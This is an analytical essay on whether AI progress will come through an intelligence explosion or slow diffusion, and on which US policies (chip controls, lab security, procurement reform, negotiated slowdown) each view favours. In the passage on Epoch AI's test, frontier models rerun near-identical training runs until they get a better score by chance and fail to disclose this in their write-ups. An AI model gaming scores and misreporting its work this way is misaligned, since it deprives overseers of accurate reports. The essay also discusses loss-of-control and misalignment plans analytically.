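# Preserving the AI Lead or Speeding Up Adoption: Policy Priorities under Two Views of AI Progress

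## Two views of how AI becomes powerful

Governments increasingly treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of national power, but their advisers disagree about where that power will come from. Some hold the explosion view, expecting that AI will take over AI research and improve itself so fast that its capabilities far exceed today's within months or a few years. Others hold the diffusion view, that AI's effects depend on how fast firms, agencies and armed forces adopt it, which takes years or decades even when the models improve quickly. The disagreement matters for policy, above all in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains measures that suit each view.

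Both sides use some of the same terms. An AI model is a program that a company trains on large amounts of data. Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training and running a model take computing power, or compute, most of which comes from specialised chips in data centres. A frontier lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that builds the most capable models. An open-weight model is one whose weights the company lets anyone download. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A country's lead is how many months its best models are ahead of a rival's.

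### The explosion view

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, he reasoned, the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, sceptically connects Good's argument to what is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces the next AI systems.

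The present-day argument starts from a less capable machine than Good's. It requires AI that is skilled at AI research, which may be an unusually easy field to automate. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, explains why. Much of the work consists of finding optimisations in complicated software, designing and testing experiments, and building the interfaces through which people use the models. A great deal of that is software engineering, at which current models are already highly competent. From there the argument has four steps.

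1. AI writes the code. This has largely happened. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in the newsletter Import AI (2026) in May that nearly everyone Clark met at frontier labs now programmed entirely through AI systems. In the same month, as Salvaggio notes, Anthropic put the share of its merged code that its model Claude had written at 80%.

2. AI runs the experiments. A typical experiment changes one part of the training recipe, trains a model with it and compares the score with that of the old recipe. Here the change is recent and fast. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites Anthropic's own figures, by which Claude "led" over 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, against less than 1% in February.

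3. AI automates the whole of AI research, including the choice of what to study and the judgement of what a result is worth. No lab has got this far. OpenAI said in September 2026 that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening yet and that nobody should pursue it until it was safe.

4. Progress speeds up, because each improvement in the models is also an improvement in the workforce that makes the next one.

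The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, explained it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. With a fixed stock of compute and a roughly fixed stock of data, better AI uses both more efficiently to make still better AI, and the loop runs through many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out. Ten years of progress might then fit into six months.

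Whether a loop of this kind speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly the easy ideas run out. Suppose, as a simplification, that every doubling in the quality of AI software also doubles the amount of research the AI workforce can do, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling takes 1.6 times as much research as the one before, it takes 0.8 times as long. The next two doublings then take 9.6 and 7.7 months, and in theory an unlimited number would fit into five years. If each doubling takes 2.5 times as much research, the next two take 15 and almost 19 months. Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before. Real research also needs compute for experiments, which does not double just because the software has, so the real threshold is below two. Nobody has measured these quantities well. Ho and Whitfill of the research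 group Epoch AI, who have reviewed the debate, consider its data and assumptions shakier than most people realise, and call for experiments to replace them.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents the four steps as a dated scenario. Published in April 2025, it follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In early 2026, OpenBrain's models make its algorithmic research 50% faster. By March 2027 they outperform the best human programmers, but research runs at only about four times its unaided pace because coding is just one of the things that limit it. By September a newer model is better at AI research than any human, and research runs at about fifty times its unaided pace, limited mainly by compute for experiments. Superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every field, follows within months. At fifty times the normal pace, a three-month lead is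 equivalent to more than twelve years of ordinary research, which is why people who find the scenario credible care so much about small leads.

*AI 2027* is not meant as a single firm prediction. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the co-authors, said that they had wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story can be. Its overall timing was close to the median forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, held when they began writing, which means he thought it about as likely as not that events would unfold more slowly.

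### The diffusion view

Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor gave the diffusion view its best-known statement in their essay "AI as Normal Technology", which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Some readers have misunderstood the word "normal", which in this sense also covers electricity and the internet. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) puts AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo and colleagues make the same comparison, but they expect the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade to exceed that of the Industrial Revolution, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects to take several decades.

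Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four parts of AI progress that people tend to conflate, each with its own limit on how fast it can happen. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products that use those methods. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption spreads.

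Of the limits they describe, they emphasize the one on invention least. They point out that AI researchers have a history of crowding around popular ideas, and that the field sidelined neural networks, the basis of all today's leading models, for decades. They also cite a study of citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers. They accept that AI might one day speed up invention without limit, but they think automation is more likely to increase gradually than suddenly. Their main argument does not depend on invention being limited, because they think the benefits and risks of AI come mostly from its use, and faster invention would still have to pass through the slower stages.

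Innovation is slow when a product has to be improved through real-world use. DeepMind's program AlphaZero could teach itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced better data. This took more than two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so a developer may have to repeat the learning process in each sector, and sometimes in each firm.

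Adoption and diffusion are slower still. In medicine and other fields where errors are dangerous, caution and regulation hold them back, often for good reason. One of the essay's examples is a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it drew on the diagnosis it was meant to predict.

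Even where safety is not at stake, habit and the way work is organised slow the adoption of AI. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, yet it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Similarly, electric power did little for measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station opened. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they also redesigned the factory around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

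Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. Extending their argument to claim that armed forces will adopt AI as slowly as hospitals or factories would require separate evidence. Their policy advice centres on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would do damage if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

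### What is scarce, and how the views mix

On the explosion view, time at the frontier is the scarce resource. The first to build AI that can do AI research gains abundant expertise of every kind, and a rival who gets there six months later may never close the gap. On the diffusion view, capable models will be fairly easy to obtain, but the capacity to use them will be scarce: usable data, staff who know what the tools can and cannot do, and managers willing to reorganise the work. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, finds the same division among states. Middle powers such as Japan, India and the members of the European Union hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it. Segal warns that they will never catch up if AI can rapidly improve itself.

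In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) think it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*. The two views do conflict as complete pictures of the world. But how fast models improve is a separate question from how fast the economy changes, so a person can expect rapid progress in models and slow change in the economy. Patel (2026) comes close to this position in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. Patel expects AI research to be automated soon, but calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic abilities to learn on the job.

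Narayanan also attaches a condition to the diffusion framework, defending it "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and names recursive self-improvement as a candidate. Even then, Narayanan thinks no achievement inside a lab would suddenly put everyone else out of work. This combination matters for policy because a government might face a race at the frontier while the economy is slow to adopt AI.

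### The evidence in late 2026

The most direct evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. At Anthropic's invitation, METR researchers spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

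Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other labs. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of what the researchers had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top. Still, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges the result to be several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timetable and suggests that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation applies one company's results on tasks with clear answers to parts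 of research that have no clear answers.

In a September 2026 note, weeks before METR published its finding, Narayanan argued that observers were skipping steps. Narayanan distinguished between handing tasks to AI, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion, and used software engineering as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write almost all their code and ship somewhat faster, but it remains unclear whether users are better off. Narayanan expects people to keep the work that falls between tasks, which is hard to specify but still essential. METR's finding partly answers this argument because it concerns how fast models improve rather than how busy researchers are, but it does not address the later steps.

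Epoch AI tested one of those links in October 2026 (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked two frontier models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a post-training technique, a way of improving a model after its main training. Epoch measured their work against a technique that people had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access, and had to do everything from the first idea to the final analysis.

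Neither model came close to matching the human method. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its technique made training much slower, and at equal running time it achieved only 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Owen and Bye report that Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance. Both models also repeated near-identical training runs until they got a better score by chance, and neither disclosed this properly in its write-up, so people had to check everything by hand.

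Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, did better, though their training data probably included the human method. Astra scored highest, with a partial reconstruction of that method. Both still fell short of the original, as did Fable 5 when the testers gave it the paper itself. Models therefore seem to be limited in carrying out ideas as well as in coming up with them. This was a single task, and Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

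Other tests had similar results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, says that agents now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but concludes from two case studies that they can't yet do open-ended research. In the September note, Narayanan lists creativity and judgement among the weaknesses, but says developers may overcome them soon. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that rank highest on its index of general capability.

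Patel has nonetheless moved towards the explosion view. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, dated 13 November, Patel expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. In 2024 AI struggled with school competitions, and it has since solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI proves theorems but has shown little sign of asking deep questions. Patel replies that AI labs have little need for deep questions because they are looking for recipes that train better models, and a score shows whether a recipe works. This is a strong reply, but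 the models failed Epoch's test, which was a task of this kind with a score to beat.

Erdil is not persuaded that the loop will run far. In the 27 November debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo, Patel put Erdil's probability of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. Erdil himself said 10–20% over the next three years. His median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the probability of the explosion above 50% and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. They agreed that their probabilities do not differ much and that even the lower one calls for a serious plan.

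### Two families of policy

A government has to act before it knows which view is right. Regret is how much worse its choice turns out than the choice that would have been best. A robust policy does acceptably well whichever view proves right. Most of the measures under discussion fall into two groups.

Lead-preservation is policy that aims to keep or widen the lead. People who hold the explosion view tend to put it first. It comprises:

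- export controls on advanced AI chips, on the equipment that makes them and on remote access to them;
- security at frontier labs and data centres, to keep rivals from stealing model weights, together with measures against distillation;
- government oversight of frontier labs, through testing, reporting and powers to delay or block a dangerous model.

Adoption-acceleration is policy that aims to bring existing AI into use sooner, and to better effect, in government, the armed forces and the economy. It appeals most to people who hold the diffusion view. It comprises:

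- procurement reform, so that agencies and armed forces can buy AI in months instead of years;
- the work inside those organisations that makes a purchase useful, such as putting data in order, testing tools and changing procedures;
- training for workers and managers;
- help for firms, especially smaller ones, that would otherwise adopt AI late or badly.

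## How a belief about AI progress leads to a policy priority

People who expect an intelligence explosion tend to prioritize preserving the AI lead because faster progress makes each month of a lead worth more. A small calculation illustrates this, though a government couldn't fill in the real numbers because nobody measures capability in units that would allow it.

### A worked illustration

Suppose that the power a country gets from AI equals the capability of its best models multiplied by how much its organisations use them. Capability doubles g times a year, both in the leading country and in a rival that is L months behind. The leader's models are then better than the rival's by a factor of

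2^(gL/12)

The exponent is the number of doublings that fit into the lead. At one doubling a year, a six-month lead contains half a doubling, which gives a factor of about 1.4. At ten doublings a year, it contains five, which gives a factor of 32. Doubling adoption gives a factor of 2 at either rate.

| Doublings a year | Time to double | Value of a 3-month lead | Value of a 6-month lead | Value of a 12-month lead |
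|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 10 | 1.2 months | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 |

A lead is worth more than a doubling of adoption only when it is longer than one doubling time, which is a year in the slowest case here and about five weeks in the fastest.

Governments usually choose between changes smaller than a whole lead or a doubling of adoption. Suppose a chip rule would lengthen the lead by two months, and a training programme would raise adoption by a quarter. The training programme would add 25% to the country's relative power at either one or ten doublings a year. The chip rule would add 12% at one doubling a year, but would more than triple that power at ten. To match the training programme, the chip rule would have to lengthen the lead by almost four months at the slower rate, but by less than two weeks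 at the faster one.

### What changes when the assumptions fail

The multiplication treats adoption as a fixed level, but much of the difference between organisations is delay. If one country's armed forces take a year longer than the rival's to put a new model into service, a six-month lead in the labs becomes a six-month deficit in the field. At one doubling a year, the models they use are weaker than the rival's by a factor of 1.4, and at ten doublings a year by a factor of 32. By this calculation, a month saved in procurement is worth as much as a month added to the lead, and fast progress raises the value of both. People who hold the explosion view can answer that the first important user is the lab itself, which puts a new model to work on AI research almost immediately. That is true of the race to build better models, but military and economic results still depend on how long everyone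 else takes to adopt them.

The formula also assumes that rivals cannot steal the leader's advantage. If a rival can steal the weights of each new model within a month of its completion, the lead in models is one month, however far behind the rival's researchers are. At ten doublings a year, the theft cuts the leader's advantage from 32 to 1.8. At one doubling a year, the advantage falls only from 1.4 to 1.06, so security matters far more when progress is fast. A lead in adoption is much harder to steal, because the rival would still have to reorganise its own factories.

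The formula also has no threshold at which one side wins outright, so even a large advantage is temporary. A lead is worth whatever the leader gains during it. If progress slows after a burst of five doublings, the rival goes through the same five doublings six months later and most of the gap closes. Anyone who expects a permanent advantage must also assume that the leader can do something irreversible in those six months, such as disabling the rival's weapons or its AI programme. If that is possible, being first matters even when the margin is small and progress is slow. In many everyday uses, however, capability stops mattering beyond a certain point. For example, once a model processes invoices without mistakes, a better one adds little.

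The two countries may also progress at different rates. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gives an example in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), set in a future where AI drives extreme economic growth. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the American one would be about nine times larger after ten years, even if they started at the same size. Anything that keeps growth high for a decade, including adoption, could then matter more than a lead of a few months.

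### Three camps and their policies

Joseph Webster of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, makes the same inference without the arithmetic in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (2025). Webster sorts the people who work on AI and national security into three camps and works out what each should want. The camps differ mainly in what they expect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Webster defines as AI with human-level intelligence.

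| | Sprinters | Marathoners | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | AGI soon, and a lasting advantage for the country that gets it first | Gradual change, sector by sector, with no AGI by 2030 and perhaps none ever | AGI decades away, if it comes at all, and a danger of a bubble |
| Spending | AI before everything else, even new fighters and submarines | AI where the case for it is good | Ships and long-range weapons before AI |
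| Data centres | Huge sites for training models | Smaller sites near the people who use the models | No more than proven demand requires |
| Talent | Immediate visas for top researchers | Science education, and recruitment through partners such as India | Digital literacy for the general public |
| Chips and allies | A strict chip embargo | A long-term network of partner countries | Doubts about chip controls, which might keep China from wasting money on AI |

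The sprinters hold the explosion view and the marathoners the diffusion view. Webster places Narayanan and Kapoor among the skeptics, which fits their doubts about AGI but not their comparison of AI with electricity. Marathoners and skeptics both expect AI to spread slowly, but the marathoners want to spend money on speeding it up, while the skeptics would rather spend it on ships. Doubling adoption appeals only to people who think today's models are already worth using widely.

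Webster recommends the marathoners' approach "for now", mainly because a government can scale it up or down. If the United States sprints and AGI does not arrive, the country will have spent hundreds of billions of dollars and neglected its other defences while China strengthens its industry. It could share the cost by letting allies and Middle Eastern states build some of the data centres, but Webster concedes that Chinese companies might then obtain the chips. If the United States follows the skeptics and they are wrong, it will have few ways to recover.

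In August 2025, Webster also judged AGI unlikely in the near term. That judgement is weaker now because a year later Claude was leading a quarter of Anthropic's research. The argument from flexibility has held up better, but it is incomplete. Webster warns the skeptics that observers tend to notice advances in AI late, and the same lag would hurt marathoners who plan to speed up once they see an explosion coming. At ten doublings a year, they would have weeks to react, while secure data centres take years to build.

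In *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, an interview released by the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, Council fellow Sebastian Mallaby sets out the explosion argument in order to reject it. As he describes it, the argument is that nobody can catch up with the leader once its models write all the code for their successors. Some people add that such models will be intelligent enough to work out for themselves how to be useful to a company or an army. If so, there is little point in paying for adoption now, since later models would do that work unaided.

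Mallaby calls this the "singularity delusion" in "The AI Trilemma", his February 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay with Sebastian Elbaum. He expects long arguments inside every institution about supervision, who is liable for mistakes and whether customers have agreed to let an AI use their data. Running a model across a whole economy also takes data centres and electricity, however intelligent the model is. These are good reasons to expect slow adoption in a bank. They have less force inside a frontier lab, which needs chips and power too but has no customers to consult before it lets a model run experiments.

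In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson argues that the most urgent disputes about AI policy are fundamentally about whether AI is a normal technology. He can understand a government that considers AI normal and lets the chipmaker Nvidia sell powerful chips to China. He can equally understand one that considers AI abnormal and stops companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* likewise argues for looser chip controls on the condition that superintelligence is far off.

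These pairings are tidy, but people who agree about the speed of progress often disagree about what to do.

### Fast progress without a race

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published "Superintelligence Strategy", which takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously and therefore argues for deterrence. A state that rushes to build superintelligence may lose control of it, which would endanger every other state. If it keeps control, its rivals face a power they cannot resist. Either prospect gives rivals a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and the threat of sabotage may deter states from trying.

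On this view, the 32-to-1 advantage in the illustration is what a rival cannot accept, so a longer lead might make the leader less safe. But deterrence requires rivals to find out how far a secret project has got and to strike before it finishes, and an intelligence explosion would leave them little time for either.

Daniel Kokotajlo wants a negotiated slowdown instead. His team, the AI Futures Project, followed *AI 2027* with a second scenario in July 2026. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommendation rather than a prediction, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview from the same month, Kokotajlo describes five options that a president might have in 2028 or 2029:

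- **Plan D**, for "default" or "do nothing": the companies race through the intelligence explosion as fast as they can and help the government put AI in charge of military work, so as to beat China.
- **Plan C**, or "burn the lead": the United States still races, but gives up part of its lead to make room for safeguards. It never slows down by more than a few months.
- **Plan B**: the United States does the same and also tries to hold China back, perhaps by sabotage.
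- **Plan A**: the United States and China agree to slow down, and each can verify that the other is doing so.
- **Plan S**: governments shut the development of superintelligence down.

All five plans start from much the same forecast. Plans B, C and D keep the race going but differ in what the lead is for. Under Plan D, the lead is a source of power, while under Plan C it also provides time to work on safety.

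*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) had earlier used the same letters for a separate set of plans. It ranks them partly by how much time they allow for safety work: ten years with strong international cooperation, one to three years if the US government secures the lead, and two to nine months if a leading company has only its own lead to use. Time a country uses for safety work shortens its lead. At ten doublings a year, using three months of a six-month lead this way cuts the advantage from 32-fold to 5.7-fold.

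Plan A departs furthest from lead-preservation. The two governments would ban AI research that runs fast enough to cause an intelligence explosion, and would make labs publish how they train their models. Other companies and countries would be free to catch up. Kokotajlo wants them to, because he fears what a few executives or one president could do with AI that nobody else has. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the data centres the other had built since signing, so that neither would start a new race with far more compute than before.

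The two governments would not have to trust each other. Alexander explains that only a few companies and factories can design and make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory. The team estimates that customer records and the size of data centres would reveal about 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion with the rest. China would have a reason to sign because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position.

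Axios' *First look* (2026) reported Plan A's call for a "verified slowdown" when the plan came out. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists among the most common objections that America would never do it and that China never would. The plan's authors also think it unlikely, giving it or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the plan is carried out, and defends it only as better than the alternatives.

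Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own AI companies first and then invite China to do the same. He says much Chinese progress builds on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. If he is right, the United States could slow down and keep about the same lead, which would greatly weaken the most common argument against oversight, that it would let China win the race. But if American progress stopped for long enough, Chinese companies might learn to advance without it.

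Alexander admits that if AI is merely on course for a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, the case for Plan A disappears. Without a forecast of faster progress, hardly anyone would consider measures this drastic. But the choice among the measures depends on other beliefs. Someone who thinks a lab can control a superintelligence has reason to race, while someone who doubts it, as Kokotajlo does, has nothing to gain from a race whose winner would be the first to lose control.

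### Slow diffusion with controls and oversight

Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to chip controls in principle. In a 2026 reply to Thompson, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call the controls "a modest intervention" and point out that countries routinely restrict sensitive exports to protect a lead in innovation. Their view of AI as a normal technology does not imply support for chip sales, though Thompson pairs the two.

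They object only to what they call extraordinary interventions. An intervention is more extraordinary the more it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal processes of government. They worry most that governments will try to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading at all. They argue that chip controls cannot do that when publicly available models are only months behind the best ones. A government that still wanted to stop the spread would have to license new models and restrict open-weight ones.

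The same reply contains a reason why slow diffusion does not settle the question of oversight. An attacker can use a model on the day it comes out, without waiting for organisations to adopt it. Someone can therefore expect decades of gradual economic change and still worry about next month's model. Narayanan and Kapoor propose to meet this danger with resilience, for instance by helping hospitals, schools and power grids find and fix flaws in their software before attackers do.

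In response, Mallaby wants a federal authority to test every frontier model before release, as the Food and Drug Administration tests medicines, and to block any that would help with a biological weapon or a serious cyberattack. People usually associate this measure with the explosion view, but Mallaby supports it even though he rejects the singularity.

His doubts about chip controls have little to do with the speed of progress either. He distinguishes the danger of a war between superpowers from the danger that criminals, terrorists or rogue states get hold of powerful AI. During the Cold War, he argues, parity between the superpowers helped prevent a war, so somewhat stronger Chinese AI might even be stabilising. He is more afraid of Chinese labs, which he puts eight months behind, matching Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, and releasing the weights to everyone.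 He would accept somewhat looser chip controls in return for China's help in preventing that. His argument doesn't depend on how much AI improves in those eight months, which in the illustration is a factor of 1.6 at one doubling a year and about 100 at ten doublings a year.

He is also a counterexample to one reader's comment under the *AI 2040* announcement, which claimed that people who do not believe in superintelligence have no reason to want a deal with China.

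The diffusion view can also support chip controls. Webster's marathoners expect running models to matter more than training them, and a country that is short of chips cannot serve a model to hundreds of millions of people or put one in every factory, however good its research is. If adoption decides who gains power from AI, withholding chips holds a rival back by slowing its adoption. But the same premise can also support selling the chips so that other countries come to depend on American products, as David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, has argued. The choice between these policies depends on how soon China could replace American chips with its own and whether its dependence would give the United States any real influence, and a belief in slow diffusion does not settle either question.

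### Forecasts that suit the forecaster

People can also reason in the opposite direction and adopt the forecast that suits a policy or a business they already favour. Henry Farrell, a political scientist, touched on this in the newsletter Programmable Mutter in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration was proposing worldwide limits on the export of AI chips. Farrell saw five bets in the plan:

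- that more compute keeps making AI better, and that only the most advanced chips will do;
- that AGI is close;
- that export controls can really keep the chips from China;
- that the office in charge has the staff and information to run the system;
- that the next administration will go along with it.

The bet on AGI affects the value of all the other bets, because Farrell expected a lead to matter less and fade sooner if AGI was not close. He added that if the breakthrough was imminent, the United States would not need to get everything right, only to stay ahead for long enough. Belief in an imminent breakthrough therefore makes chip controls look more valuable and lowers the standard they have to meet, so that belief deserves close scrutiny. Farrell was confident that AGI was not close. He quoted with approval a warning from Narayanan and Kapoor that AI companies have a commercial incentive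 to make bold forecasts and a record of saying what suits their business.

Transformer's 2026 history, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, gives two examples. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in a widely read 2024 essay that the free world's survival depended on winning the race to AGI, and soon afterwards started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres. *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI* (Maréchal, 2026) describes how SpaceX, the rocket and AI company, went public in June 2026 with an investor pitch that relied heavily on AGI or superintelligence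 being near. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) adds a political motive, since people who present superintelligence as inevitable can also present themselves as the only ones able to make it safe.

According to Transformer, officials in the Biden administration adopted the ideas that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. But these ideas spread mostly after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the month after the first sweeping chip controls. This timing suggests that the ideas helped justify an existing policy, but does not prove it, because some of the officials who designed the controls had been thinking about the risks of advanced AI for years.

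The Trump administration still spoke of an AI race, but officials began to measure success by how widely the world used American technology. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, dismissed imminent AGI as "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". That forecast also had supporters with a commercial interest. Nvidia, which earns money from every chip it sells, called export controls misguided, while Anthropic, whose Chinese competitors need those chips, asked for stricter ones.

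Companies profit from both forecasts, so the charge of self-interest cannot show which is right. The charge also fits some forecasters badly. The founders of DeepMind were already worried about superintelligence in 2010, when, as Mallaby recalls, AI could not recognise a photograph of a cat and there was little money in the idea. Kokotajlo's forecast leads him to ask governments to stop AI companies from doing what they most want to do. Webster similarly points out that some of the sprinters are national security officials, such as Ben Buchanan, who came to their view on technical grounds. Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic and also paid for think tanks that shaped the Biden policy, which makes Transformer's criticism of those circles harder to dismiss as partisan.

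States may pick convenient forecasts as well. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on applying AI across industry and does not mention AGI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that this strategy matches China's strengths, such as a broad industrial base and plenty of data from particular sectors. Chinese labs have fewer advanced chips and less money, so relying entirely on compute would make little sense for them. Webster adds that Chinese technologists have reasons to keep quiet about AGI even if they expect it, because the Communist Party sees it as a possible threat to political stability. A country in China's position might therefore behave in much the same way whatever its leaders believed. This weakens the argument, often made by American advocates of the diffusion view, that China's calm is evidence that no race to AGI is under way.

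An official weighing these forecasts can discount what interested parties say and give more weight to what outsiders can measure. By that standard, Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a training method is better evidence than any executive's prediction. METR's finding about Anthropic falls between the two, because the analysis was independent but the data came from the company.

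## What the 2025 US AI Action Plan chose

On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration set out its AI policy in *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025). The plan contains no forecast of how fast AI will improve. The largest group of its recommendations would both preserve the lead and speed up adoption. Of the rest, more would speed up adoption than preserve the lead.

### Three pillars

The introduction describes a race for global dominance in AI. Whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem", it argues, will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. An ecosystem includes chips, models and the applications people build on them, so this race is wider than a contest to build one decisive system first. The plan has three pillars:

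- Innovation covers deregulation, open-weight models, research, worker training, and the use of AI in business, government and the armed forces.
- Infrastructure covers data centres, electricity, chip factories, the workers who build all these, and cybersecurity.
- International diplomacy and security covers exports of American AI to allies, export controls against adversaries, tests of frontier models for national security risks, and biosecurity.

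Part of the innovation pillar fits the diffusion view. The White House writes that AI is held back by its "limited and slow adoption", particularly in large, established organisations, and not necessarily by a shortage of models or tools. It blames distrust, poor understanding of the technology, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk, and singles out health care as especially slow. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept most of this diagnosis, but they would be warier of the remedy, a "try-first" culture across American industry, because they think hospitals often have good reasons for caution.

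Other passages would suit someone who expects an intelligence explosion. The plan describes denying "our foreign adversaries access" to compute as a matter of national security. It recommends that officials explore using location checks to find smuggled advanced chips, and that they control exports of the components of chipmaking machines as well as the complete machines. It calls for data centres for military and intelligence work to be "resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors", partly because future AI may be far more capable. It also calls for the government to test frontier models for their potential to help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

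However, none of these passages requires a belief in an explosion. The White House values compute for "economic dynamism" as well as for new military capabilities, and a rival that is short of chips will also adopt AI more slowly. It says American models should be tested because they preview what adversaries will soon have. That assumes rivals will soon catch up, which is hard to reconcile with a lead that becomes decisive.

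### Sorting the recommendations

GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* gives the usual figure of more than 90 policy actions. AGORA's archived copy of the plan, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has 103 bullet points, including one on national security evaluations that appears twice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts the main provisions by responsible agency and type of action, but neither shows which priority an action serves.

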